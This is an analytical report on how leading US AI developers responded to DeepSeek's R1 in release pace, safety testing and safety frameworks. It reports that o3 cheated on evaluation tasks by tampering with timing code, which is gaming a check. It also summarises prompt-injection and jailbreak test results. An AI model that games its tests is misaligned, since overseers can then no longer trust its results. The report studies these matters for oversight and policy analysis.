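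Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged that DeepSeek's general model, V3, was weaker than the leading American models, which he counted as another factor of two in cost. On those assumptions, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier. He said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $45 million, for example, an eighth would be $5.6 million, which is what DeepSeek reported for V3.

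The weak point in Amodei's argument is his guess of a fourfold improvement each year. In 2020, his team had estimated improvements from better algorithms at only 1.68-fold a year. At that rate, V3 should have cost about 30% as much as the older American models, and DeepSeek's figure would look well ahead of the trend. Amodei replied that progress had probably sped up since then and that the old estimate left out better hardware. He also noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after GPT-4, did better on almost every test at about a tenth of the price. That supports a fast trend, although it compares prices rather than training costs.

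He put V3 close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, which fits the later outside estimate of 9.8 months. R1 interested him less because it "essentially replicates" what OpenAI had done with o1. He explained that developers were still spending so little on training models to reason that several could reach the same level at once. He expected the gap to widen again as spending rose, but that was a forecast. Even by his account, DeepSeek had nearly caught up in the newest kind of model.

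Amodei wrote that the fall in costs was expected, but that it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to show it. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would require millions of chips. If China could get that many, it might put more of its talent and money into military uses than the United States would and take "a commanding lead". If it could not, the United States and its allies would be ahead at least for a time, and might stay ahead by using AI to build better AI.

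DeepSeek had built R1 despite the controls, but Amodei argued that they had never been meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000, worth around $1 billion. He argued that smugglers can hide a trade of that size, but not one of $10 billion or $100 billion. His case therefore depends on whether the United States could enforce the controls at that larger scale, which R1 did not test.

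The danger Amodei described in his essay was Chinese military power. He wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, and he did not discuss whether their models were safe.

### Amodei on safety and the race

In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the safety of DeepSeek's model in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find in textbooks or on Google. Amodei said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against giving such information. He added that he did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", but that they might be later that year or the next.

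Amodei gave no scores and did not say which DeepSeek model he meant. Both claims fit the results Anthropic gave Congress later in 2025, although "no blocks whatsoever" was too strong for the May update of R1, which refused a few of the dangerous questions.

In the same interview he said a lead mattered for safety because, if the United States and China were level, both would have reason to keep going unless the evidence of danger was very strong. With a two-year lead, American developers could perhaps spend six months making their own systems safe. He saw export controls as the best way to get that lead, though he admitted that the plan "may be futile". He also called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, a common argument against American safety laws.

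Amodei explained more directly than the other executives how capability parity, where a rival's models perform about as well as the leaders', could make a developer less cautious. His colleague Jack Clark later put R1 about six months behind, so a six-month delay for safety would have used up the lead. Amodei took the prospect of parity as a reason to slow China down. A developer that accepted his reasoning but doubted that export controls would work could just as easily conclude that it should test less.

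### Zuckerberg, Nadella and Hassabis

Zuckerberg took investors' questions about DeepSeek on 29 January, in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025). He said the news had "only strengthened our conviction" that Meta was right to give away its model weights. He expected one open-source standard to spread around the world and thought it important for the United States that the standard be American. Meta hoped to adopt some of DeepSeek's advances. He said it was too early to know what those advances meant for spending on data centres, but he would bet that heavy spending would remain an advantage. Meta planned capital spending of $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025.

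Zuckerberg's answers did not mention how people might misuse R1 or Meta's Llama models. He and Amodei also disagreed about how much the open weights mattered. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the availability of a model's weights was mostly "a red herring", because what mattered was how powerful the model was. Zuckerberg saw DeepSeek as a threat to Llama's position because its weights were open.

Nadella praised R1 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, before the market fell. He called it "super impressive" and said that people should take Chinese developments "very, very seriously", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella touts DeepSeek's open-source AI as "super impressive"*. On 27 January he wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!", referring to the idea that people may use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently. Planet Money's *Why the AI world is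 suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) called this a "happy spin" on the episode.

Nine days after R1's release, Satya Nadella told investors in a call published by Microsoft (2025) that DeepSeek had "some real innovations" and that cheaper AI was "all good news" for a company selling cloud computing and PC software. Microsoft had added R1 that day to the catalogue of models it offers developers. Nadella mentioned that it came with content filters, security scanning and automated red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), but said nothing else about safety. Microsoft had therefore judged R1 fit to offer its customers, though with protections that a downloaded copy lacks.

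In Paris on 9 February, just before the AI summit there, Hassabis said R1 was probably "the best work I've seen come out of China" but contained "no actual new scientific advance", according to NBC Miami's *DeepSeek's AI model is ‘the best work' out of China*. He also said it "changes things on a geopolitical scale". The next day he called DeepSeek's cost figure of less than $6 million misleading because it seemed to cover only the final training run, Sun and Mackenzie (2025) reported in *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*. He was right about that, but he gave no figures to support his claim that Google's Gemini models were more efficient.

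In Paris, Hassabis talked about the risks of artificial general intelligence, which he defined as a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have. He thought it was perhaps five years away and society needed to prepare. He did not connect those risks to R1 or to a closer AI race.

### What they had said before R1

Altman's view of China had changed a great deal since 2023, mostly before R1. In June 2023 he told a conference in Beijing that "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher" and that making advanced AI safe would need the best minds from around the world, including China's, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023). By July 2024, in the Washington Post opinion piece *Who will control the future of AI?* (2024), he was describing a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI with "no third option" and calling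 the American lead "far from guaranteed".

In that piece, Altman called for better security, more data centres and power plants, clearer export rules and new global institutions, according to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024). Even then, GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* called his argument "not new". He had also made his claim about compute before, predicting in March 2024 that it would be "the currency of the future", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. His admission that OpenAI's own lead would shrink came only after R1.

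Even before R1, Amodei's main worry had shifted from starting an AI race to losing one. He recalled at the Council on Foreign Relations that, shortly before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months, partly because it was unsure that it wanted to "kick off a race". But his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* called for democracies to lock down the supply chain for AI. In early January 2025, he and Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, published an article asking for stronger chip controls.

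He told ChinaTalk that his wish to keep the United States ahead was "not anything new" and that he had just not talked about it before. But he had already argued for it publicly in the two earlier pieces. Anthropic had also been tracking DeepSeek for more than a year, so R1 gave him a new example for a policy he already supported.

Zuckerberg's support for open models also predated R1. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that Meta had "long pushed" Llama as an alternative to closed models. In his prepared remarks on the earnings call, before anyone asked about DeepSeek, Zuckerberg predicted that Llama and open source could become the most advanced and widely used models that year. Nadella said Microsoft had seen large gains in efficiency "for years now".

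### New evidence or a convenient example?

One reading is that the leaders revised their views because the evidence had changed. Altman's remark about a smaller lead supports this best, because it was awkward for a company that sells access to the most capable models. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a Chinese company had joined the three to five American companies able to build near-frontier models. Nadella's warning to take China seriously came before the fall in share prices gave him any need to reassure investors.

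A more sceptical reading is that each leader used R1 to argue for what his company already wanted. Amodei asked for chip controls, Zuckerberg for American open models, and Altman for more compute. Nadella predicted more demand for what Microsoft sells, and Hassabis said that Google's models were better value. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summed up Amodei's essay as a case for living under all-powerful American AI instead of Chinese AI. Ifri (2025), a French institute for international relations, compared the American reaction to the alarm over Huawei's advanced phone chips, and argued that Washington regularly singles out an adversary to spur the growth of its technology sector.

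The two readings are compatible, because the first is mainly about facts and the second about policy. The leaders had new evidence that the gap had narrowed, and several acknowledged it. But they responded with different policies, each close to what the speaker had favoured before. Altman's comment on openness is the main exception, since it went against OpenAI's practice at the time. Even his admission about the lead was useful to OpenAI, which cited a narrowing American lead when it lobbied the government in March.

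The developers' claims could be true even when they had an interest in making them. Hassabis was right about the cost figure, and Amodei did not exaggerate R1's danger, though doing so could have strengthened his case for controls. Silence about safety is weak evidence in some settings, such as earnings calls, where investors ask mostly about money. It is stronger evidence in Amodei's essay, which discussed DeepSeek and national security at length.

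The policy positions also lasted. Semafor reported that Amodei was still combining support for chip controls with calls for caution in another long essay in January 2026. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that in July 2026 he called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation, while Zuckerberg argued for giving people wide access to AI. It also reported that Altman was trying to support both positions.

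## Did developers release models faster or test them less?

OpenAI and Anthropic released leading models more often in the year after R1 than in the year before. In April 2025 people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that safety testers were getting much less time than before. There is little evidence that DeepSeek caused either change. Altman promised faster releases in direct response to R1, but OpenAI released its next model on the schedule it had set before R1 came out.

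### Altman's promise and o3-mini

Altman wrote on X on the night of Monday 27 January 2025 that "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill. In the full post, which BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* reproduces, he named no model or date, and added that OpenAI was mostly excited to keep following its research plans. The promise passes the citation test because he made it in a post about R1, but it was substantive only if OpenAI then moved a launch date.

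OpenAI released o3-mini four days later. That day, Wired's *DeepSeek Has Gotten OpenAI Fired Up* reported that the launch was ahead of the original schedule, and investingLive's *OpenAI to launch new o3 model for free today* (2025) repeated this and presented the early launch as a response to DeepSeek. An OpenAI spokesman said the end of January had always been the goal.

The public record supports the spokesman. When OpenAI set the end-of-January date on 20 December, it also gave outside safety researchers until 10 January to apply for access, according to Willison. On 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "now finalized a version" and planned to ship it in about "a couple of weeks". Windows Central quotes the post, and Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes ‘o3 mini’ reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* gives the same timetable. The model came out 14 days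 later. Wired's sources may have known of a later internal date, but OpenAI could hardly have brought the release forward by more than a few days.

R1 is a more plausible reason for the price. On 23 January, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini, according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*. OpenAI had never offered a reasoning model for free before, and DeepSeek had been offering R1 free in its app for three days. The timing is consistent with a response to R1, although Altman may have planned the free access earlier too.

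The promise did not speed up the release of the full o3 model, which was more capable than o3-mini. Quartz reported in December that OpenAI planned to release o3 shortly after o3-mini, but it came out on 16 April, 75 days after o3-mini. Customers got an early version of o3 on 2 February, six days after Altman's post, when OpenAI launched Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI is more likely to have brought forward Deep Research than o3-mini, but it had not previously announced a launch date for Deep Research to compare with the actual one.

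### What OpenAI tested before the two launches

OpenAI (2025) published a system card for o3-mini on the day of release. Under its Preparedness Framework at the time, the company rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, and could release a model only if its ratings were medium or below after safeguards were applied. It rated o3-mini low for cybersecurity and medium for persuasion, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and autonomy, meaning the ability to act without human direction. No earlier OpenAI model had reached medium for autonomy.

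External testers worked on a near-final version of o3-mini. In one exercise, they wrote requests they expected to produce harmful answers, then compared the replies of three models whose names were hidden. They rated o3-mini about as safe as o1 and clearly safer than GPT-4o. In another, which began on 4 January, members of the public tried to jailbreak o3-mini on a site run by the security company Gray Swan. On average, 3.6% of attacks on o3-mini succeeded, compared with 1.9% for o1 and 4.0% for GPT-4o.

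OpenAI then trained the model a little further and judged that these results still held for the released version. It ran nearly all its other tests on that final version, but nobody outside the company repeated the outside testing on it, so that testing was a compromise. However, the outside testing had started more than two weeks before R1 came out, and nothing in the card suggests that OpenAI shortened it after R1's release.

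OpenAI launched Deep Research without a system card and published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) 23 days later, on 25 February. According to the card, OpenAI ran safety tests and internal reviews before giving the product to subscribers on its most expensive plan, and tested it further before widening access. One concern was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page for the model to follow. In one such test using images, attacks succeeded in 5 of 27 attempts before OpenAI added its safeguards and in 1 of 38 afterwards.

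If the card is accurate, OpenAI did the essential tests on time but published its report late, so for three weeks nobody outside the company could check what it had found. Releasing the product in stages reduced the risk, because fewer people could use it while testing continued.

### Counting releases before and after R1

Whether developers sped up depends on which releases count. The table below includes a model if it had a new name or version number and the developer presented it as its largest or most capable so far. It excludes smaller models such as o3-mini, updates that kept an old name, specialised coding models, and products such as Deep Research. Release dates are the first day the public could use a model without an invitation, even as a preview. Each year starts on 20 January.

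| Developer | Year before R1 | Year from R1 | Average gap before, in days | Average gap after, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (13 May), o1-preview (12 September), o1 (5 December) | GPT-4.5 (27 February), o3 (16 April), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | 103 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (4 March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Claude Opus 4 (22 May), Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November) | 108 | 68 |
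| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (8 February), Gemini 1.5 Pro (9 April), Gemini 2.0 Flash (11 December) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 February), Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November) | 154 | 143 |

Across the three companies, the number of releases rose from 8 in the first year to 13 in the second, and the average gap between a company's own releases fell from 124 days to 85. The average includes only gaps between releases in the same year. For OpenAI in the first year, these were 122 days from GPT-4o to o1-preview and 84 days from o1-preview to o1, an average of 103.

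These numbers are small. If each of the 21 releases had been equally likely to fall in either year, the second year would have had 13 or more about 19% of the time. The counts also depend on the table's rule, which leaves out a much improved model that Anthropic released in October 2024 because it kept the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Including it would raise Anthropic's first-year count from two to three.

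The pattern of releases does not fit well with the idea that R1 set off a rush. Altman had promised to bring OpenAI's releases forward, but Anthropic sped up at least as much, even though its chief executive had called R1's cost unsurprising. Google hardly sped up. Releases were also not concentrated in the months after R1, with six of the 13 coming in the first half of the year and seven in the second. OpenAI's shortest gap was the 29 days between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Google released Gemini 3 Pro during that gap, so competition from Google is a more likely reason for the hurry than DeepSeek.

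### Other reasons for shorter gaps

Reasoning models made frequent releases easier. A developer can improve its product by giving an existing base model more reinforcement learning instead of training a new one, which is the most expensive step. For R1, the reinforcement learning took about 5% as much chip time as training the base model. OpenAI was already benefiting from this before R1, when it previewed o3 three months after releasing o1-preview.

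DeepSeek published R1's training method, and any developer could learn from it. This may have indirectly led to faster releases without changing anyone's attitude to risk. The effect was probably smaller at OpenAI, which already had a working method, than at companies that were still catching up.

Naming also affects the count. OpenAI released two improved versions of GPT-5 under new version numbers within five months, while in 2024 it released several improved versions of GPT-4o under the same name. Some of the apparent acceleration may come from companies announcing smaller improvements as new models.

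A shorter gap between releases does not in itself mean more risk. A small update may need less new testing than a new base model, particularly if the developer can run most of its tests automatically. Risk grows when testing time shrinks faster than the size of the changes between models.

### Less time for testers at OpenAI

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing time from months to days. According to an Investing.com summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the tests had become less thorough and that testers had fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the change "reckless".

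OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke, who was responsible for its work on severe risks, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance" in testing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Automation can explain part of the difference, because a program can put thousands of standard questions to a new model overnight. But it is a weaker substitute for the experts who complained, who spend weeks looking for dangers that nobody has yet written a test for.

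OpenAI released o3 five days after the newspaper's report, which can be checked against OpenAI's system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, tested early versions of both models for 15 days. Government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom also had early access and tested for risks including biological and cybersecurity ones. Fifteen days is longer than the shortest periods the newspaper reported but far shorter than six months. That figure also covers only one outside group, and the complaints may have been about the time given to OpenAI's own staff or to testers working on other risks.

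In that time, METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. For example, when asked to make a piece of software run faster, o3 tampered with the timing code in 5 of 24 attempts. METR did not conclude that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but it warned that tests on a fully trained model can give only limited assurance. A short evaluation can therefore find real problems without showing that the testers have found them all.

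The evidence linking OpenAI's shorter safety testing to DeepSeek is weak. Investing.com mentions competition from "new Chinese entrants such as DeepSeek", but City AM names Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was racing against. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, names no competitor. None of the three cites anyone inside OpenAI as making the link to DeepSeek.

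OpenAI had already cut its testing time before R1. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported employees' complaints that the company had compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week to meet a May launch date. Most of the drop in testing time from months to days had happened by mid-2024, when DeepSeek was little known outside the field, so the six months spent testing GPT-4 are a poor baseline for measuring R1's effect.

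### Late and missing safety reports

In the first half of 2025, several developers published safety reports late or not at all. The table compares some of the main releases from that period with GPT-4o, released in 2024.

| Model or product | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Same day | None |
| Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
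| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | Same day | None |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Same day | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | Test results online after a month |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | Same day | None |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Same day | None |

OpenAI's longest delay in the table came before R1. In the three months after R1's release, it published cards on time for its most capable models, including GPT-4.5. OpenAI (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 posed no significant increase in risk over existing models. Anthropic published its cards on time throughout. If R1 had pushed the whole industry to publish less about safety, these cards should have been late too.

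OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. That reason concerned OpenAI's own reasoning models, which did better on many tests, rather than a competitor's models. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's results were not enough to establish whether the new model was safe. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, when the company added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, it said the model had gone through standard safety evaluations and put the results on a new web page. OpenAI had published less, and later, than for its leading models, but it had not skipped testing altogether.

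Google's delay is more serious because Gemini 2.5 Pro was its best model. In July 2023, Google had promised the White House that it would publish safety reports for major new models more powerful than any then available. For *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) asked the company about the delay. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but it would not say whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

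Google then published six pages, about three weeks after the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called them "meager". He thought Google might not have finished its tests, or might have decided to hold back the results until it released the model to all users. The first explanation would mean that Google had loosened its release rules, and the second that it had become less open. Google said it had tested the model before release, which favours the second explanation, but the six pages left out the results that would have settled the matter, such as those of attempts to get instructions for biological weapons.

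Google published a longer report in late June, but the dispute continued. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that the UK's AI Security Institute had been among the testers. Part of the disagreement was over what counts as a release. Google called the March version a preview, although the public could use it and the company was promoting it to American students. The lawmakers asked Google to treat the first day of public access as the release date and to publish its reports on a fixed timetable. Google's earlier promises were vague enough on both points that it could claim to have kept them.

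Nolan and Kahn pointed to rivalry among the big technology companies and to the new administration's lighter approach to regulation. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told them that the pressure to be first and fastest was "more prevalent than it used to be". Neither Google nor its critics blamed DeepSeek, though R1 may have added to that pressure. OpenAI's releases also added to it, and they competed with Google's more directly.

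DeepSeek also did not speed up the OpenAI release that competed with it most closely. In July 2025, Altman delayed OpenAI's first open-weight language model in years to allow more safety tests, Phillips reports in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*. The model came out on 5 August.

### Release pace in 2026

Releases stayed frequent in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March, 84 days after GPT-5.2, with a specialised coding model in between. That gap is close to the company's average of 72 days in the year after R1. OpenAI's release notes list a smaller version, GPT-5.4 mini, on 18 March and an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, from the next series, on 28 May. R1 was about 14 months old in March, so newer competitors and better methods are more likely reasons for this pace than R1.

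## Did safety frameworks become looser after R1?

Some frameworks did become looser, but no developer cited DeepSeek as the reason. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the option of lowering its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Both companies also took on some new duties in the same revisions.

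OpenAI's safety framework has a competitor clause, which lets a developer change its requirements because of what another developer has released. Anthropic wrote such a clause three months before R1's release. No developer has publicly invoked one.

| Date | Document | What became stricter | What became looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Less frequent testing; competitor clause |
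| 3 February 2025 | Meta, first framework | First written limits on release | Nothing, as it had no earlier framework |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2 | Recommended security levels; a plan for deceptive models | Adoption may depend on other developers |
| 4 February 2025 | Google, AI Principles | Nothing comparable | Pledge on weapons and surveillance removed |
| 10 February 2025 | xAI, draft framework | First written limits, for future models only | Nothing, as it had no earlier framework |
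| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 | New threshold for help with weapons programmes | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Safeguards for some internal use | Competitor clause; persuasion removed; less testing of fine-tuned models |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3 | New threshold for harmful manipulation | No major duty |
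| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Regular public risk reports | Promise to pause removed |

### Competitor clauses before R1

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was published in September 2023 and already had an emergency exception. If a reckless actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

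The October 2024 version extended this to ordinary competitors. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required of itself, because its own model would add little risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government to regulate. The argument from marginal risk was already part of a leading developer's policy before R1's release.

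Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists, among its past changes, other duties that the company loosened at the same time. Anthropic now allowed six months of accumulated improvements to a model before repeating its full set of tests, up from three. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of well. It also dropped a commitment to protect its less capable models against distillation attacks, because those models had no dangerous abilities to copy. Unauthorised distillation became one of American developers' main complaints about DeepSeek a few months later.

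OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had no competitor clause when R1 was released. OpenAI (2023) had published the framework in December 2023 as a "living document" and committed to repeating its tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. OpenAI's (2025) progress report for the Paris summit, published on 7 February 2025, 18 days after R1, still presented the framework as the company's guide to safe deployment.

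### The frameworks of February 2025

Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI published frameworks in the week before the summit or on its opening day, as the Seoul promise required. These were the first frameworks from Meta and xAI.

Meta's framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" one of the framework's catastrophe scenarios if the risk could not be reduced, and would not release a model that gave significant help towards one. These duties were new, but the word "uniquely" makes the first depend on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available. If attackers could do the same thing with a model they had already downloaded, Meta's model would no longer enable it uniquely, and Meta could apply a lower standard without invoking any clause or announcing a change.

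The second version of Google DeepMind's framework recommended a level of security for each dangerous capability, with the strongest protection for models that could automate AI research. It also set out how the company would deal with a model that deliberately deceived its developers. But Google DeepMind described the measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did the same. This competitor clause is broader than Anthropic's because it could apply even if no rival had built anything dangerous. It also lists no conditions, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Google DeepMind had used it.

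The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, released in September 2025, eight months after R1, added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. It also extended safety reviews to some uses of advanced models inside the company.

xAI's document was a draft that applied only to future models it had not yet begun to develop. The final version, in August 2025, set numerical limits. For example, xAI's models were to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with biological weapons. A number is easier to check than a promise to be careful, though a lot depends on which requests xAI chose for the test.

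Google's clearest loosening that month was to its AI Principles, which are separate from its safety framework. On 4 February it removed from them a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google had adopted the list in 2018 after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone video. In the post announcing the change, Demis Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika pointed to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and wrote that democracies should lead it.

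The removal came after R1 and was substantive, but Hassabis and Manyika did not mention DeepSeek. Hassabis did call R1 geopolitically important five days after the removal, so it may have been on his mind. But OpenAI had already dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta had opened its Llama models to US defence agencies that November, so Google was catching up with its American competitors at least as much as it was responding to DeepSeek.

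### OpenAI's framework of April 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm, and the Critical level if it creates a new route. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well if the model is Critical.

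The competitor clause applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, on four conditions:

1. **Confirmation.** OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this.
2. **Disclosure.** It must publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements.
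3. **Overall risk.** It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. **Relative protection.** Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this claim.

OpenAI's framework also takes rivals into account in a less visible way. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee, decides whether a model's safeguards are adequate and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. In every such decision, the group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from dangerous models that other companies have already released, and the four conditions do not apply to this step. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

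The thresholds are better protected against this kind of drift. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline excludes R1 and every later model, so OpenAI cannot cite rivals' progress as a reason to rate a model less capable of harm, only as a reason for weaker safeguards.

Persuasion was one of four risk areas in OpenAI's 2023 framework. OpenAI later moved it to its usage rules and misuse investigations because persuasion did not meet its new definition of severe harm. This was a loosening, because OpenAI no longer had to test models for persuasion before release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi argued for restoring the category, recalling that its Critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. One safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn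 (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure before release. Neither OpenAI's explanation nor the researcher's defence concerns DeepSeek.

OpenAI also reduced its testing of fine-tuned models. If it has found a model to be below the High level, versions it fine-tunes or distils from that model will not ordinarily need additional safety measures unless it has reason to believe their capabilities have increased significantly. The weakness in this rule is that testing is the usual way to discover such an increase. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". But OpenAI kept a stricter standard for models whose weights it plans to release, and it expects to fine-tune those models as an attacker would.

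The rule about doubling computing power also disappeared. OpenAI now chooses when to test a model during development, based on its own forecasts.

Other parts of the framework became stricter. OpenAI must now have safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues harmful aims of its own, before widely using a model with High cybersecurity capability inside the company. It must also report on how well its safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a comparison of the two versions, notes that only cybersecurity triggers the misalignment rule and judges that, despite the stricter parts, the framework as a whole is not "much of a commitment". *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim stated in its title. The framework partly supports this claim, since it lets OpenAI's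 leaders reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

OpenAI gave several reasons for the revision. One was that better reasoning methods let it release models more often, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. It also referred to "a growing number of labs producing frontier AI models". That would include DeepSeek, whose R1 was the most prominent example in April 2025. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), puts the competitor clause under the heading of "shifts in the frontier landscape".

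The clause is therefore a substantive change that came after R1, but it only hints at a connection. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, which had its own competitor clause, is a more direct source. OpenAI's footnotes credit that policy as a parallel for its new reports, and Meta's framework as an influence on how it chose which risks to track, so OpenAI's staff had evidently read Anthropic's policy. They could have thought of the clause without R1, though R1 may have made it seem more urgent.

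### Would R1 have met OpenAI's conditions?

R1 would almost certainly not have triggered the clause, because it was not dangerous enough. OpenAI wrote in the April framework that even without safeguards, its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. R1 was at best about as capable as o1, so it could hardly have crossed a threshold that OpenAI's newer models had not reached. Anthropic's tests of R1 in biology, computer security and AI research also support this conclusion.

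If a future model were like R1 but more capable, some of the conditions would be much easier for OpenAI to meet than others. Confirmation would be simple because anyone can download an open-weight model, test it and try to remove its safeguards, whereas OpenAI would have to rely partly on a rival's own reports to judge a closed model. OpenAI could also meet the disclosure condition without depending on anyone else.

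The requirement to stay more protective than the rival would be very easy to meet. R1's May update complied with 94% of malicious requests in CAISI's jailbreak test, so an American developer could let its own model's compliance rate rise to 90% and still be more protective than DeepSeek. The requirement would be hard to meet only if the rival had reasonable safeguards, and in that case the clause would probably not apply.

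This leaves overall risk as the most important condition. If an OpenAI model and a downloadable one gave attackers equal help, removing OpenAI's safeguards might add little danger. But R1 was behind the newest American models, so lowering the safeguards on one of OpenAI's newest models would have given attackers help they could not get from R1. A rival would have to catch up fully before this condition could be met. OpenAI would judge this itself, with no outside body to confirm it.

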